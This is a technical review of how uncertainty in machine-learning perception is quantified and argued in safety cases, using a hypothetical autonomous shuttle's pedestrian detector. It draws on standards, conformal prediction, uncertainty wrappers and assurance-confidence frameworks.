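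Terms borrowed from different fields may still conflict. The *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026), written for models that interpret optical pulse signals, uses terms from both measurement and machine learning. In measurement, the "standard uncertainty" of an estimate is a standard deviation, and a "coverage interval" contains the value with a stated probability. With a uniform prior, the shuttle's 8 misses in 10,000 encounters give an estimated miss rate of 0.0009, a standard uncertainty of 0.0003 and a 95% coverage interval from 0.0004 to 0.0016.

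The guide also expresses uncertainty as normalised entropy, which is the entropy of a prediction divided by the highest value it could have. An image with a score of 0.93 has a normalised entropy of 0.37. "The uncertainty of the detector" could therefore correctly refer to either 0.0003 or 0.37.

DIN's requirements and recommendations fall under twelve headings. Some, such as "Calibration", "Overconfidence" and "Statistical confidence", concern the estimates. Others concern the sources of uncertainty, whether people can understand the results and the method, and how the method fits into the larger system. The twelve sections take up less than four pages, whereas an informative annex on calibration alone takes up six.

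The scope further limits the document's use for the shuttle. The DIN document lists autonomous mobility among its applications but sets no uncertainty criteria for safety functions, which it illustrates with the detection of people in a hazardous area. The shuttle's developers can use it to choose and check a method, but not to decide how much uncertainty about a pedestrian is too much.

### An international version in preparation

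On 6 August 2024, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) registered a project for a technical specification, TS 25223, *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*. The specification will define terms and describe methods for every stage of an AI system's life. According to the proposal, which IEC circulated for comment, existing AI standards do not treat the subject in detail.

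The planned contents closely match DIN's. Definitions come in Clause 3, general aspects of uncertainty in Clause 4, applications in Clause 5, methods in Clause 6 and requirements in Clause 7, followed by two explanatory annexes and an annex of use cases. The proposal does not mention the DIN document, but the similarity suggests that DIN's text was the template. The proposed scope is wider, covering AI systems in general, and does not repeat DIN's exclusion of safety functions.

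The choice of authors may matter more than the outline because it gives safety engineers a say in the definitions from the start. ISO/IEC assigned the project to a joint working group on functional safety and AI systems, made up of the ISO/IEC subcommittee for artificial intelligence and the IEC subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508.

In June 2026, almost two years after registration, ISO/IEC still listed the project at stage 20.00, the code for a newly registered project. According to the catalogue entry, a working group has prepared a draft.

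A separate proposal, ISO/IEC's *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Reliability assessment of AI systems*, went to a ballot in November 2024. It would cover reliability statistically. If both projects succeed, the detector's scores would probably fall under one document and its miss rate under the other, so the two drafting groups would have to coordinate their terms.

### Learned components in road vehicles

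*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI. It gives principles for building an assurance argument for each project. ISO explains that applications vary too much, and the technology changes too quickly, for it to set detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk.

In its part on safety requirements, ISO includes a subclause on deriving "refined AI safety requirements to manage uncertainty" for supervised learning, the method used for the shuttle's detector. Other subclauses cover how to define the range of inputs, restrict inadequate outputs, and choose metrics and thresholds. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO recommends deriving the requirements from several sources, including the definition of the inputs,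 safety analyses, and weaknesses found during operation. For the shuttle, one such requirement could set a separate limit for misses at dusk. If the operator later finds that the detector often misses wheelchair users, another requirement could set a separate limit for those misses.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already translated the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that no such translation exists for Level 3 vehicles, which drive themselves in limited conditions and ask a person to take over when necessary.

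The shuttle's limit of 1 miss per 1,000 encounters has the same gap. Suppose the town accepts one injured pedestrian in ten years and the shuttle has 100,000 encounters a year. At the limit, the detector would miss 1,000 pedestrians over the ten years, so the limit is strict enough only if no more than 1 miss in 1,000 leads to an injury. ISO leaves the analysis of hazards and risks to other standards, so a developer who follows ISO/PAS 8800 could meet the limit without knowing whether it is the right one.

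ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, is a general report on AI in safety functions for all industries. As ISO describes it, the report classifies an AI system by the task it performs and by how well existing standards can show that the technology is safe. For Class I, an existing standard such as ISO 26262 is enough. The shuttle's developers can use these classes to judge how far the older standards apply, but not to decide how to express a detector's uncertainty. IEC lists the report among documents that do not consider uncertainty quantification in detail.

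### Uncertainty in system models

The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry consortium, publishes languages and data formats for modelling software and systems. Its *Precise Semantics for Uncertainty Modeling* (PSUM, 2024) defines a format for recording uncertainties so that engineers can attach them to requirements, designs and tests. *Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2* (2026) calls PSUM the first standard for modelling uncertainty in model-based systems engineering, where engineers keep a system's design in linked models instead of separate documents.

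PSUM's central idea is that an uncertainty belongs to a statement which somebody believes. A record for the shuttle might look like this:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Belief agent (who holds the belief) | The safety assessor |
| Belief statement | The detector misses at most 1 pedestrian per 1,000 encounters in the tested conditions |
| Uncertainty topic | The miss rate |
| Source of indeterminacy | Missing information: only 10,000 encounters |
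| Nature and reducibility | Epistemic, partially reducible |
| Evidence | The recordings and the count of misses |
| Degree of belief | 67% |

The format can also record how a figure changes over time. In OMG's example of a home alarm, the probability that the system fails to switch on its monitoring function falls from 10% to 2%. Tools can link the evidence to OMG's separate format for assurance cases, so the same test recordings could support a claim in the shuttle's safety case and explain the uncertainty about that claim.

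OMG defines uncertainty as a deficiency of the information or knowledge that somebody needs to understand a statement's content, consequence or likelihood. The wording resembles a definition that OMG quotes from the risk-management standard ISO 31000. It suits epistemic uncertainty better than aleatoric uncertainty, because OMG attributes the latter to the world's "inherent stochasticity", which missing information does not cause. Zhang and colleagues build on PSUM but depart from OMG's general definition by defining aleatoric uncertainty as independent of anybody's knowledge.

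PSUM also contains formal rules that a tool can check. An aleatoric uncertainty must be irreducible, and an epistemic one must be partially or fully reducible. In OMG's own example, Betty thinks that a room is 3 m long, with a precision of 0.001 m. OMG classifies this uncertainty as aleatoric and calls it measurement uncertainty, which is not one of the five kinds that the specification defines. The rule therefore makes it irreducible, although Betty could reduce it with a better instrument. Roy and Oberkampf would call it epistemic, since the room has one fixed length that she does not know exactly.

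### Requirements and guidance

A company has to follow these documents only if a regulation, a contract or a customer requires it. A user who claims conformity with one must meet its requirements but may depart from its recommendations and informative text.

| Document | Status | What a claim of conformity involves |
|---|---|---|
| DIN SPEC 92005 | Current | Meeting the requirements in Clause 7, which also contains recommendations |
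| ISO/IEC TS 25223 | In preparation | Nothing yet |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published, with a revision due | Meeting its requirements for safety management, the assurance argument and other activities |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published | Nothing, because a technical report only informs |
| PSUM | Published | Building a software tool that can export and import models in OMG's format |

Since 10 February 2026, ISO has listed ISO/PAS 8800 as a document to be revised (stage 90.92). The revision could adopt definitions from TS 25223 if they are ready in time.

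Conformity to PSUM guarantees less than conformity to the other standards, because it applies to the tool and not to the data engineers enter. A conforming tool would accept an invented miss rate as well as a measured one. OMG also describes its specifications as advisory only.

### "Confidence" in the shuttle's safety case

An assessor and a machine-learning engineer could both follow these documents and still misunderstand each other over the word "confidence". Kulaga uses it for a model's own estimate, and calls a model overconfident if it assigns high confidence to wrong predictions. ISO uses "confidence" in the title of Clause 15 for trust in the software with which developers build and train a model. For OMG, the degree of belief is how confident a belief agent is that a belief is valid, and the agent can be a person, an institution or a machine. The statistical meaning is different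 again:

| Meaning | What the confidence concerns | Shuttle example |
|---|---|---|
| A model's score | One image | The detector gives the presence of a pedestrian a score of 0.93 |
| A classical confidence level | How often a method of calculating bounds gives a correct one | At 95% confidence, the miss rate is at most 0.00144 |
| A degree of belief | A statement that somebody accepts to some extent | The assessor is 67% sure that the miss rate is within the limit |
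| Confidence in a tool | The software used in development | The developers have checked that the training software stores labels correctly |

Suppose the engineer reports "95% confidence" because the detector's average score for the label it chooses is 0.95. An assessor could take this to mean that the tests support the town's limit at the 95% level, when they support it at only about 67%. Retraining the network to give higher scores would not change how many pedestrians it missed in those tests.

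PSUM's format could clear up this misunderstanding. One record would list the detector as the belief agent, with a statement about one image and a degree of 0.95. The other would list the assessor, with a statement about the miss rate and a degree of 0.67. The engineer and the assessor can accept both records because the records concern different statements. However, tools at the lower of OMG's two conformance levels may leave out beliefs and belief statements, which contain the information that distinguishes the two figures.

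The engineer and the assessor could still disagree about the kind of uncertainty in a statement such as "nobody is behind this van". The engineer considers only the shuttle's camera and records the uncertainty as aleatoric, which makes it irreducible under PSUM's rule. The assessor knows that a second camera across the street would remove about 98% of it and records it as partially reducible, which the same rule allows only for epistemic uncertainty. Both records are valid in PSUM, but they contradict each other.

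The two would agree if the statement began "judging only by the shuttle's own camera". PSUM's format allows such a condition, but no rule requires engineers to write it down.

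## Using a model's uncertainty scores as safety evidence

A detector's score describes one image, but the town's limit applies to a rate over many encounters. Developers can still use scores to support a claim about that rate if the shuttle relies on the detector only when the score indicates low uncertainty. The evidence is then a count of the misses that still occur when the shuttle relies on the detector. Papers on object detection often give safety as the reason for estimating uncertainty, but Aravantinos and Schlicht observe in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* that researchers seldom work out how the estimates would support safety engineering.

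### From a score to a bound on misses

Getting from single scores to a failure rate takes four steps:

1. Choose a score that tends to be high when the detector is wrong, such as the entropy of its prediction.
2. Set a threshold, using data that play no part in training or in the final count.
3. Hand every case above the threshold to a fallback, such as slowing to walking pace.
4. Keep the score and threshold fixed, run a new test, and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate among the accepted cases.

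A selective predictor is a machine-learning system that can withhold its answer. Answering fewer cases can lower the error rate among the answers it gives, but withholding answers does not by itself guarantee anything. For example, *Selective Monocular Precession Estimation under Geometric and Evaluation Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on spacecraft vision, uses fixed engineering rules to reject doubtful results. It states that these rules carry no statistical guarantee, and its reports leave the field for calibrated confidence empty.

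*SafeGround* (2026) shows how to choose an uncertainty threshold with a guarantee, for models that locate items on a computer screen. For a given threshold, it calculates the share of accepted predictions that are wrong, using exact Clopper–Pearson bounds to allow for the limited data. It picks the threshold that accepts the most predictions while keeping the error share within the user's limit.

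Suppose the shuttle's developers have fixed a threshold in this way and then apply it to the 10,000 test encounters:

| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian detected | 9,698 | 294 | 9,992 |
| Pedestrian missed | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 9,700 | 300 | 10,000 |

The accepted encounters have a miss rate of 2/9,700, or about 0.0002, with a 95% upper bound of about 0.00065. This meets the limit of 0.001, which the bound of 0.00144 without the threshold did not. The figures would be weaker evidence if the developers had adjusted the threshold on these same recordings until it caught six misses, because part of its success would then be luck.

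The drawback is that the shuttle falls back in 3% of encounters, and in 294 of those 300 cases the detector had found the pedestrian anyway. The shuttle will also slow down in some scenes without pedestrians. If the threshold flags 3% of the 90,000 such scenes in the earlier example, that adds 2,700 needless slowdowns, nine for every flagged encounter.

The fallback also needs its own safety argument. The town's limit covers all encounters, and accepted misses may already use up 0.00063 of it (97% of 0.00065). The fallback may therefore fail in at most about 1.2% of flagged encounters, or roughly 1 in 80. *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* (Eilers, Burton and colleagues, 2023) adds two conditions for a monitor that detects unfamiliar situations. The situations it detects must be linked to higher risk, and it must react early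 enough for the system to reach a safe state. For example, a correct flag raised when the pedestrian is 5 m ahead comes too late if the shuttle needs 13 m to stop.

Testing the detector and the fallback together avoids a separate calculation for each. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) does this for a controller that switches to a backup. If k of N test runs fail, its theorem gives the probability of a safe run a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. With 2 failures of the whole shuttle in 10,000 runs, the lower 5% point of this distribution is 0.99937, which corresponds to a failure rate of at most 0.00063. The theorem requires independent test runs whose starting conditions come from the same distribution as in service.

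### When the traffic changes

That requirement is easy to violate. Suppose 5% of the accepted encounters (485) took place at night, and both remaining misses were among them. The miss rate at night is then about 0.004, twenty times the average. If the town extends the timetable and night encounters rise to 20%, the estimated overall miss rate quadruples to about 0.0008, even though the detector, score and threshold are unchanged. The 95% upper bound for night encounters is 0.013, and a fifth of that is 0.0026, which exceeds the limit.

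The fallback can change the detector's inputs. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that adjusting safety margins alters how the controlled systems behave, which may change the distribution of future errors and invalidate the guarantee. A shuttle that slows down more often gets longer views of people at the kerb, but people may step out in front of it more readily. Recordings from a vehicle without the fallback would show neither effect.

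In an experiment with adaptive cruise control, safety margins based on earlier prediction errors did not prevent all unsafe driving. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) tested a filter that used these margins to correct a trained controller's commands. An emergency fallback took over in only 1.36% of 90,000 steps, but 31 of the 180 drives were still unsafe. A variant with margins from whole drives reduced the number of unsafe drives to 10. The paper explicitly claims no guarantee for either version once the controller and traffic interact, and notes that the safety condition can remain unmet even when the fallback takes over.

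### Uncertainty wrappers

Calculating a separate bound for each operating condition reduces the damage from a change in traffic. Kläs and Sembach's uncertainty wrapper does this without using the detector's internals. It estimates the probability that the detector's output is wrong from circumstances that people can name, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens. According to Fraunhofer IESE, DIN SPEC 92005 uses wrappers as an example of how to meet its requirements.

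*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes how developers build such a wrapper. They train a decision tree, a sequence of yes/no questions about the circumstances, to separate situations where the detector often fails from those where it seldom does. Each leaf, or end point, of the tree represents one kind of situation. The developers then count the detector's errors in each leaf on new data that represent the intended use, and turn each count into an upper bound on the error rate at a chosen confidence level. In service, the wrapper finds the leaf for the current situation and reports its bound, along with an estimate of whether the vehicle is still within its intended scope.

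For the shuttle's accepted encounters, a tree with a single question about the time of day would give:

| Leaf | Encounters | Misses | 95% upper bound | 99.9% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,215 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.00075 |
| Night | 485 | 2 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

The shuttle could then drive normally by day and use the fallback at night. If night traffic rises to 20%, the fallback rate rises instead of the miss rate, and the operator notices at once because the shuttle is slow. Developers who added the question only after seeing where the misses occurred would have to repeat the count on new recordings.

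Wrappers typically use a high confidence level because there are many leaves. With 20 leaves at 95% confidence, one bound on average would be too low. At 99.9%, about one in 50 such trees would have a bound that is too low. However, a leaf then needs about 6,900 independent cases to support a bound of 0.001, even if none of them are errors.

Gerber and colleagues tested the method on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. They based the weather on ten years of German observations and used about 400,000 cases for calibration. A single tree's bound can jump when a pedestrian's distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 m, so they also tried a random forest, which averages many trees, to smooth out these jumps. The forest did slightly better on the usual overall measure, the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the stated probabilities (0.119 against 0.122). But the part of that error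 due to understating the detector's error rate was 0.059 for the forest and less than 0.000001 for the single tree, which makes the single tree the better choice for a safety case.

A later version of the wrapper, described by Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, uses a series of images. They combined a traffic sign classifier's answers for up to ten successive images by vote, which lowered the average error rate from 7.89% to 5.57%. The wrapper's uncertainty estimates also took into account how far these answers agreed. For 65.9% of cases, it gave an error probability of at most 0.0072 at 99.9% confidence. Multiplying the uncertainties of the single images, as if their errors were independent, gave badly overconfident estimates, because fog or a dirty lens affects the whole series.

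The same dependence weakens the bounds in this study. The calibration images came from 392 approaches to traffic signs, and the researchers altered each series 28 times to imitate different conditions. Many images in a leaf therefore show the same sign, and counting them as separate evidence makes the bound too low. Groß and colleagues also did not estimate scope compliance, because all their test images were within the intended scope.

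Even with independent data, a leaf's bound applies only to the average over all the cases in that leaf. If 1 in 1,000 daytime pedestrians uses a wheelchair, the detector could miss most wheelchair users and the daytime bound would still be correct. The tree can separate only circumstances that somebody thought to list and that the vehicle can measure.

### Conformal prediction

*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) names conformal prediction as another approach that works from outside the model and can give statistical guarantees. Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) explains why developers might want to use it. If they train a second neural network to estimate a model's errors, nothing guarantees that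 the estimates are right, so the second network has the same problem as the first model.

The usual version, as *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) sets it out, needs a trained model and n separate calibration cases. For the shuttle, these could be the 10,000 encounters with pedestrians:

1. For each encounter, calculate how poorly the label "pedestrian" fits the detector's output, for instance as 1 minus its highest pedestrian score.
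2. Sort these values from smallest to largest.
3. Take the value in position k as the cut-off, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and α is the permitted error rate.
4. In a new encounter, include "pedestrian" in the set of possible answers whenever its value is no higher than the cut-off.

With α = 0.001, k is 9,991, so 9 of the calibration pedestrians may lie beyond the cut-off. If the shuttle slows whenever the set includes "pedestrian", the probability that it fails to slow for the next pedestrian is at most 0.001. This holds for any detector, however poor, and any distribution of images. A poor detector makes the cut-off so loose that the shuttle also slows for other objects, such as litter bins.

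The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. The guarantee is also limited because its probability is an average over all the calibration sets that the developers might have collected. For the set they did collect, there is about a 46% chance that the true miss rate at this cut-off is above 0.001. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore uses a stronger guarantee that holds for most calibration sets, but requires the cases to be independent and from one distribution. At 95% confidence, this guarantee allows only 4 calibration pedestrians beyond the cut-off. The classical calculation allowed the same number of misses in 10,000 encounters, so conformal prediction does not reduce the amount of test data needed.

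The average also includes all kinds of pedestrian. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) cautions that correct coverage overall does not imply correct coverage for a subgroup, and that coverage may not hold when conditions change. Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026) make the second point more strongly in *When Environments Shift*, writing that the safety guarantees for a vehicle that plans its path among pedestrians collapse once the conditions of use differ from those of training.

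*Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) seems to contradict this. Its method predicted pedestrians' paths in five places absent from training, and the predicted sets contained the true path in 90.9% of cases on average, against a target of 90%. But the researchers recalibrated the cut-off in each place with half of the local test data, so the guarantee's assumption still held. When they calibrated on slow traffic and tested on fast traffic, coverage rose from 89.7% to 99.8% because fast vehicles were easier to predict. Calibrating on fast traffic and testing on slow traffic could just as well have pushed coverage below the target.

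Several methods are meant to restore the guarantee. If the developers know how the mix of inputs has changed, they can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, recalibrate on new, unlabelled images, using the model's own predictions as labels. In their experiments, this recovered some of the lost coverage but produced larger sets. Larger sets would make the shuttle brake more. The method's guarantee also depends on a limit on the size of the change, which someone would have to justify.

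### Experiments with safety-related metrics

Calibration alone does not measure how much an uncertainty estimate improves safety when the model makes a prediction. The estimate has no true value to compare it with, but *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) concludes that developers can still judge it by this improvement in safety.

The best-known metrics for this purpose come from *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2020), which calls a prediction "certain" if its confidence is above a threshold and assumes that the system uses a fallback for all others. The remaining error rate is the share of all inputs that the model classifies wrongly with certainty, and the remaining accuracy rate is the share that it classifies correctly with certainty. For the shuttle's encounters,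 they are 0.02% and 96.98%. The two rates have to be read together, because a model that is never certain would have a perfect remaining error rate but a remaining accuracy rate of zero.

Henne and colleagues compared five methods on three collections of small images. Deep ensembles of seven networks did best overall:

- On handwritten digits, developers could reduce the remaining error rate from 0.3% to below 0.1% with little loss of accuracy.
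- On photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10), they could reduce it from almost 12% to 2% if they accepted a remaining accuracy rate of 75%. The other 23% of images would go to the fallback.
- On German traffic signs, even the network's ordinary output scores worked surprisingly well, though other methods could push the error lower.

The ordinary scores were much less useful with a larger network, so the ranking depends on the model. Fraunhofer IKS's *how to teach ai to question itself*, an article by the institute behind the benchmark, says that the comparison also changes when the test data differ from the training data, and that no method is best for every use. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* suggests writing requirements in terms of the remaining error rate, roughly for safety, and the remaining accuracy rate, for usefulness. It notes that some methods in the benchmark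 had a remaining error rate below 0.1% and a remaining accuracy rate above 80% on traffic signs.

More recent results do not favour complicated methods either. In October 2025, netidee's *Benchmarking framerate of uncertainty estimation methods for object detection* compared four ways of adding uncertainty estimates to object detection on small devices. The simplest performed best over six datasets and eight metrics, which surprised the project team.

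Work from 2026 has moved towards considering the consequences of errors. *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (2026) chooses the threshold and type of fallback with the greatest total benefit on calibration data, penalising a missed danger more heavily than an ordinary error. It also reports how many dangerous cases neither the model nor the fallback handled, which is closer to what a safety case needs than accuracy. However, choosing the threshold with the greatest average benefit does not guarantee an upper bound on the number of those cases.

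In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) measure how much effort a perception error would require of the vehicle. When the system detects an object that isn't there, they add up the speed lost to needless braking. When it misses an object, they calculate how hard the vehicle would have to brake, or how sharply it would have to swerve, to avoid it. In two large driving datasets, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error.

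This affects how to read the remaining error rate. If the shuttle's 6 flagged misses were people on the far pavement and the 2 accepted misses were children in the road, the score would have removed three quarters of the misses without reducing the danger. Kaul and colleagues recommend their metrics for finding the errors that deserve attention, but say the metrics cannot replace tests in which the vehicle reacts to its own errors.

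### A measure for a taxiing aircraft

All these metrics evaluate a model's output. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, instead estimate the probability that the whole system has a property claimed in its safety case. Their system is an unmanned aircraft that uses a camera to taxi. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and its heading error, and a conventional controller steers. The claimed property is that the aircraft stays within 2 m of the centreline.

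Their "assurance measure" is the probability that this claim is true at a given moment. They calculate it with a Bayesian network like Gansch and Adee's, extended over time. The Bayesian network combines the current image, the neural network's estimates, the aircraft's probable position a moment earlier, and the output of a detector for unusual images. It gives a probability for each of nine strips across the runway, and the measure is the sum of the probabilities for the strips within 2 m. The measure was about 95% in one simulated scenario. The Bayesian network also forecasts the aircraft's position for the next two seconds, roughly the time the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2 m line.

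If the probability of being outside the line reaches 30%, the claim no longer counts as satisfied. The system translates the measure into a command to continue, slow down or stop. Asaadi and colleagues then compared the measure with the neural network's own estimate of position in a flight simulator, under conditions that neither had met during development:

| Neural network's training | Test conditions | Violations recognised: network / measure | Safe positions recognised: network / measure |
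|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoons, clear and overcast | Clear, 07:30 | 95% / 100% | 85% / 100% |
| Clear weather | Clear, 11:45 | 20% / 80% | 100% / 98% |
| Clear weather | Overcast, 12:15 | 1% / 99% | 100% / 80% |

In the last row, when the aircraft was outside the line, the network almost always placed it inside. The measure caught nearly all of these violations, but it would also have raised a false alarm in a fifth of the safe positions. This method comes closest of any in this section to answering the safety engineer's question, because it estimates where the aircraft is instead of whether a label is right.

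The 95% and the 30% are still not failure rates. The engineers chose 30% by judgement, to balance the danger of leaving the runway against stopping too often. A safety case could use the share of violations that the measure recognises, with a statistical bound. For example, if the measure recognised all of 100 simulated violations, that would show with 95% confidence that it misses at most 3% of them in general. Asaadi and colleagues acknowledge that their validation is not exhaustive, and they had not yet shown that the software for the measure was reliable.

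### Which scores belong in a safety case

A raw uncertainty score belongs in the safety case as part of the mechanism that triggers the fallback. Its value does not need to mean anything by itself, as long as it tends to be higher for misses, because the evidence comes from counting the misses that remain with the fallback in place.

A wrapper's bound can go directly into the safety argument for the conditions it covers if the calibration cases are independent and representative. Conformal coverage is weaker evidence for the shuttle because its developers need a figure for each condition. It counts as evidence only if the error it limits is a missed pedestrian and the guarantee holds for the calibration set the developers used.

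Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty adds little to the decision to brake. With the earlier losses of 1 for a needless stop and 1,000 for failing to brake, the shuttle should brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds about 0.001, whether the doubt comes from a blurred image or a gap in the training data. The distinction also made little difference in experiments on rejecting doubtful images. In *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* (2021), monitors that accepted roughly 80% to 84% of CIFAR-10 images raised accuracy from 82–87% to 89–93%. For a given type of network, the choice among total entropy, mutual information (the epistemic part) and a simple count of disagreeing votes made a difference of only about two percentage points.

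Eilers and colleagues point out that ensemble disagreement can also be misleading, because the members may choose different actions when several are equally good, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right. They correct for this by subtracting the disagreement measured in the most similar familiar situation.

The best argument for separating the two is that an error probability calibrated on familiar conditions may be wrong in unfamiliar ones. *DADEE* (2024) argues that safety-critical systems need estimates for both. In its robot simulation, the error rate was 0.242 when the controller ignored uncertainty. With the tolerated error rate set to 10%, it fell to 0.003 with the combined estimate and 0.037 with Monte Carlo dropout. However, a type of ensemble that didn't use the combined estimate reached 0.004, and it did slightly better than the combined estimate at two of the five settings.

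Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty would also help if the shuttle had a different fallback for each. It could creep forward for a better view of a grey smudge, and call a remote operator when it sees a street performer in a box. But the split would have to be reliable for single images, and the experiments on separating the two estimates give little reason to expect that. A better design for the shuttle is one well-calibrated error probability with a separate monitor for unfamiliar conditions. The developers can test both by counting the misses that neither flags. The aleatoric and epistemic estimates are more useful when developers are deciding whether to collect more images or buy a better camera.

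## Measuring confidence in the safety argument

A count of missed pedestrians supports the claim about the shuttle only if the recordings resemble the encounters in service, the labels are right, and the reasoning from the count to the claim is sound. Assurance uncertainty includes doubt about any of these conditions, about whether the claim is the right one, and about whether the argument will still hold next year. Some researchers describe in words where this doubt lies and how serious it is, while others try to calculate it.

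### The gap between the estimated and the actual failure rate

In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd trace assurance uncertainty to the environment, to observations of it, and to the technical system. An environment such as city traffic is complex and hard to predict. Observations of it are incomplete because cameras have limited resolution and testers record only some encounters. The system adds uncertainty because its algorithms and learned models may misinterpret sensor data. An assessor estimating how much uncertainty remains in the system must also rely on limited observations, so Burton and Herd class assurance uncertainty as a kind of observation uncertainty.

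They define the problem as a gap between two failure rates. Testers calculate the estimated rate by dividing the number of failures by the number of samples. The actual rate is the failure probability from Littlewood and Rushby's formula, which weights each failure f(x) by the probability q(x) of that demand in operation. The shuttle's safety case depends on the two being nearly equal:

8/10,000 ≈ Σ q(x) · f(x)

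Assurance uncertainty is not knowing how far apart the two sides are. The left side counts every recording equally, which is correct only if the testers recorded each kind of encounter as often as the shuttle will meet it. It also replaces the guarantee with something testers can observe. For example, they might count a pedestrian as detected if the detector's box overlaps the labelled box by half. A box around somebody's head and umbrella could pass this test and still give the braking system the wrong distance.

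### Levels of uncertainty and their severity

A confidence interval covers only part of this gap. To describe the rest, Burton and Herd use a hierarchy from the economist Sheila Dow, in which each level questions something that the level below takes for granted. They combine it with a scale by Bradley and Drechsler that grades how difficult a judgement is. Under "certainty", the assessor has full knowledge. Under "mild" uncertainty, there is enough information for a precise judgement, such as a probability. Under "severe" uncertainty, there is enough only for a partial or imprecise one, and under "ignorance" there is too little for any judgement. For the shuttle, the combination might look like this:

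| Dow's level | What is uncertain | In the shuttle's case | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance events in the world | Whether the detector will miss the next pedestrian | Mild |
| 2 | An estimate or belief, given the evidence | The miss rate for the tested mix of encounters | Mild |
| 3 | Whether the relevant evidence is complete | Whether the recordings include enough dusk, rain and wheelchair users | Severe |
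| 4 | How the situation is structured | Whether the engineers have overlooked something that causes misses | Severe, perhaps ignorance |

Burton and Herd define a high-confidence argument as one whose assertions involve only mild uncertainty at all four levels. The shuttle's argument falls short at levels 3 and 4, and they consider the gap between the two rates particularly sensitive to uncertainty at these levels. More recordings from the same route might not reduce the uncertainty at either level. They equate ignorance at level 4 with ontological uncertainty, and think only knowledge from outside the system can remedy it.

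The uncertainty about the shuttle's miss rate is "mild" because an assessor can put a figure on it, but the result is still unfavourable. The shuttle has a 67% probability of meeting the limit, which is too low.

### Assurance claim points for a pedestrian detector

Burton and Herd find where an argument needs such an assessment by using a method that Hawkins and co-authors published in 2011. The method separates the safety argument from a confidence argument, which concerns how much confidence the safety argument deserves. The two connect at assurance claim points, the places where an assertion in the safety argument itself needs support. An assertion can concern context (the background information is valid), evidence (the results are trustworthy and relevant) or inference (the sub-claims establish the claim). At each point, whoever writes the confidence argument must give grounds for believing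 the assertion, identify the remaining doubts and show that they are too small to matter.

Burton and Herd apply the method to a neural network that recognises pedestrians:

| Claim | Type of assertion | Doubt | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The range of inputs is well defined | Evidence | Nobody fully understands what constitutes a pedestrian | Detect all obstacles, human or not; restrict the environment; keep collecting observations |
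| The derived safety requirements are complete | Inference | The required properties may not cover the weaknesses that matter | Systematic safety analysis based on test results |
| Measures such as a monitor for out-of-distribution inputs limit the effect of errors | Context | Engineers who cannot define familiar inputs cannot define unfamiliar ones either | The same as for the range of inputs |
| The same claim about the monitor | Evidence | Unfamiliar inputs are rare and poorly defined, so the monitor is hard to test | Dedicated tests, including synthetic images |
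| The same claim about the monitor | Inference | Unfamiliar inputs may have little to do with the overall failure rate | Experiments on whether they cause errors, and estimates of how often they occur |

The unclear definition of a pedestrian underlies three of the five entries (the first, and the monitor's context and evidence), which affects how they can be combined in one figure. An assessor who is 90% confident in each and multiplies gets 73%. But if all three are true or false together, the right figure is 90%, because multiplying counts the same doubt three times. The first remedy is so effective because it removes this shared cause of doubt, since a system that stops for every obstacle does not need a definition of a pedestrian.

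The assessment locates doubts better than it measures them. Only two of the five entries explicitly state a severity class, while the others give a level or describe a difficulty. It is also unclear whether two assessors would assign the same levels, since Burton and Herd list trials on a range of applications as future work.

They conclude that a convincing safety case may eventually be possible if the environment is unpredictable but engineers understand the system's behaviour well, or if an opaque neural network has a simple, well-defined task. If the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain, they consider a convincing argument "not conceivable" with the methods of 2023. A neural pedestrian detector on open streets seems to belong in this group. The town could move it out of the group by starting with a short, fenced route in daylight and extending the service as evidence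 accumulates.

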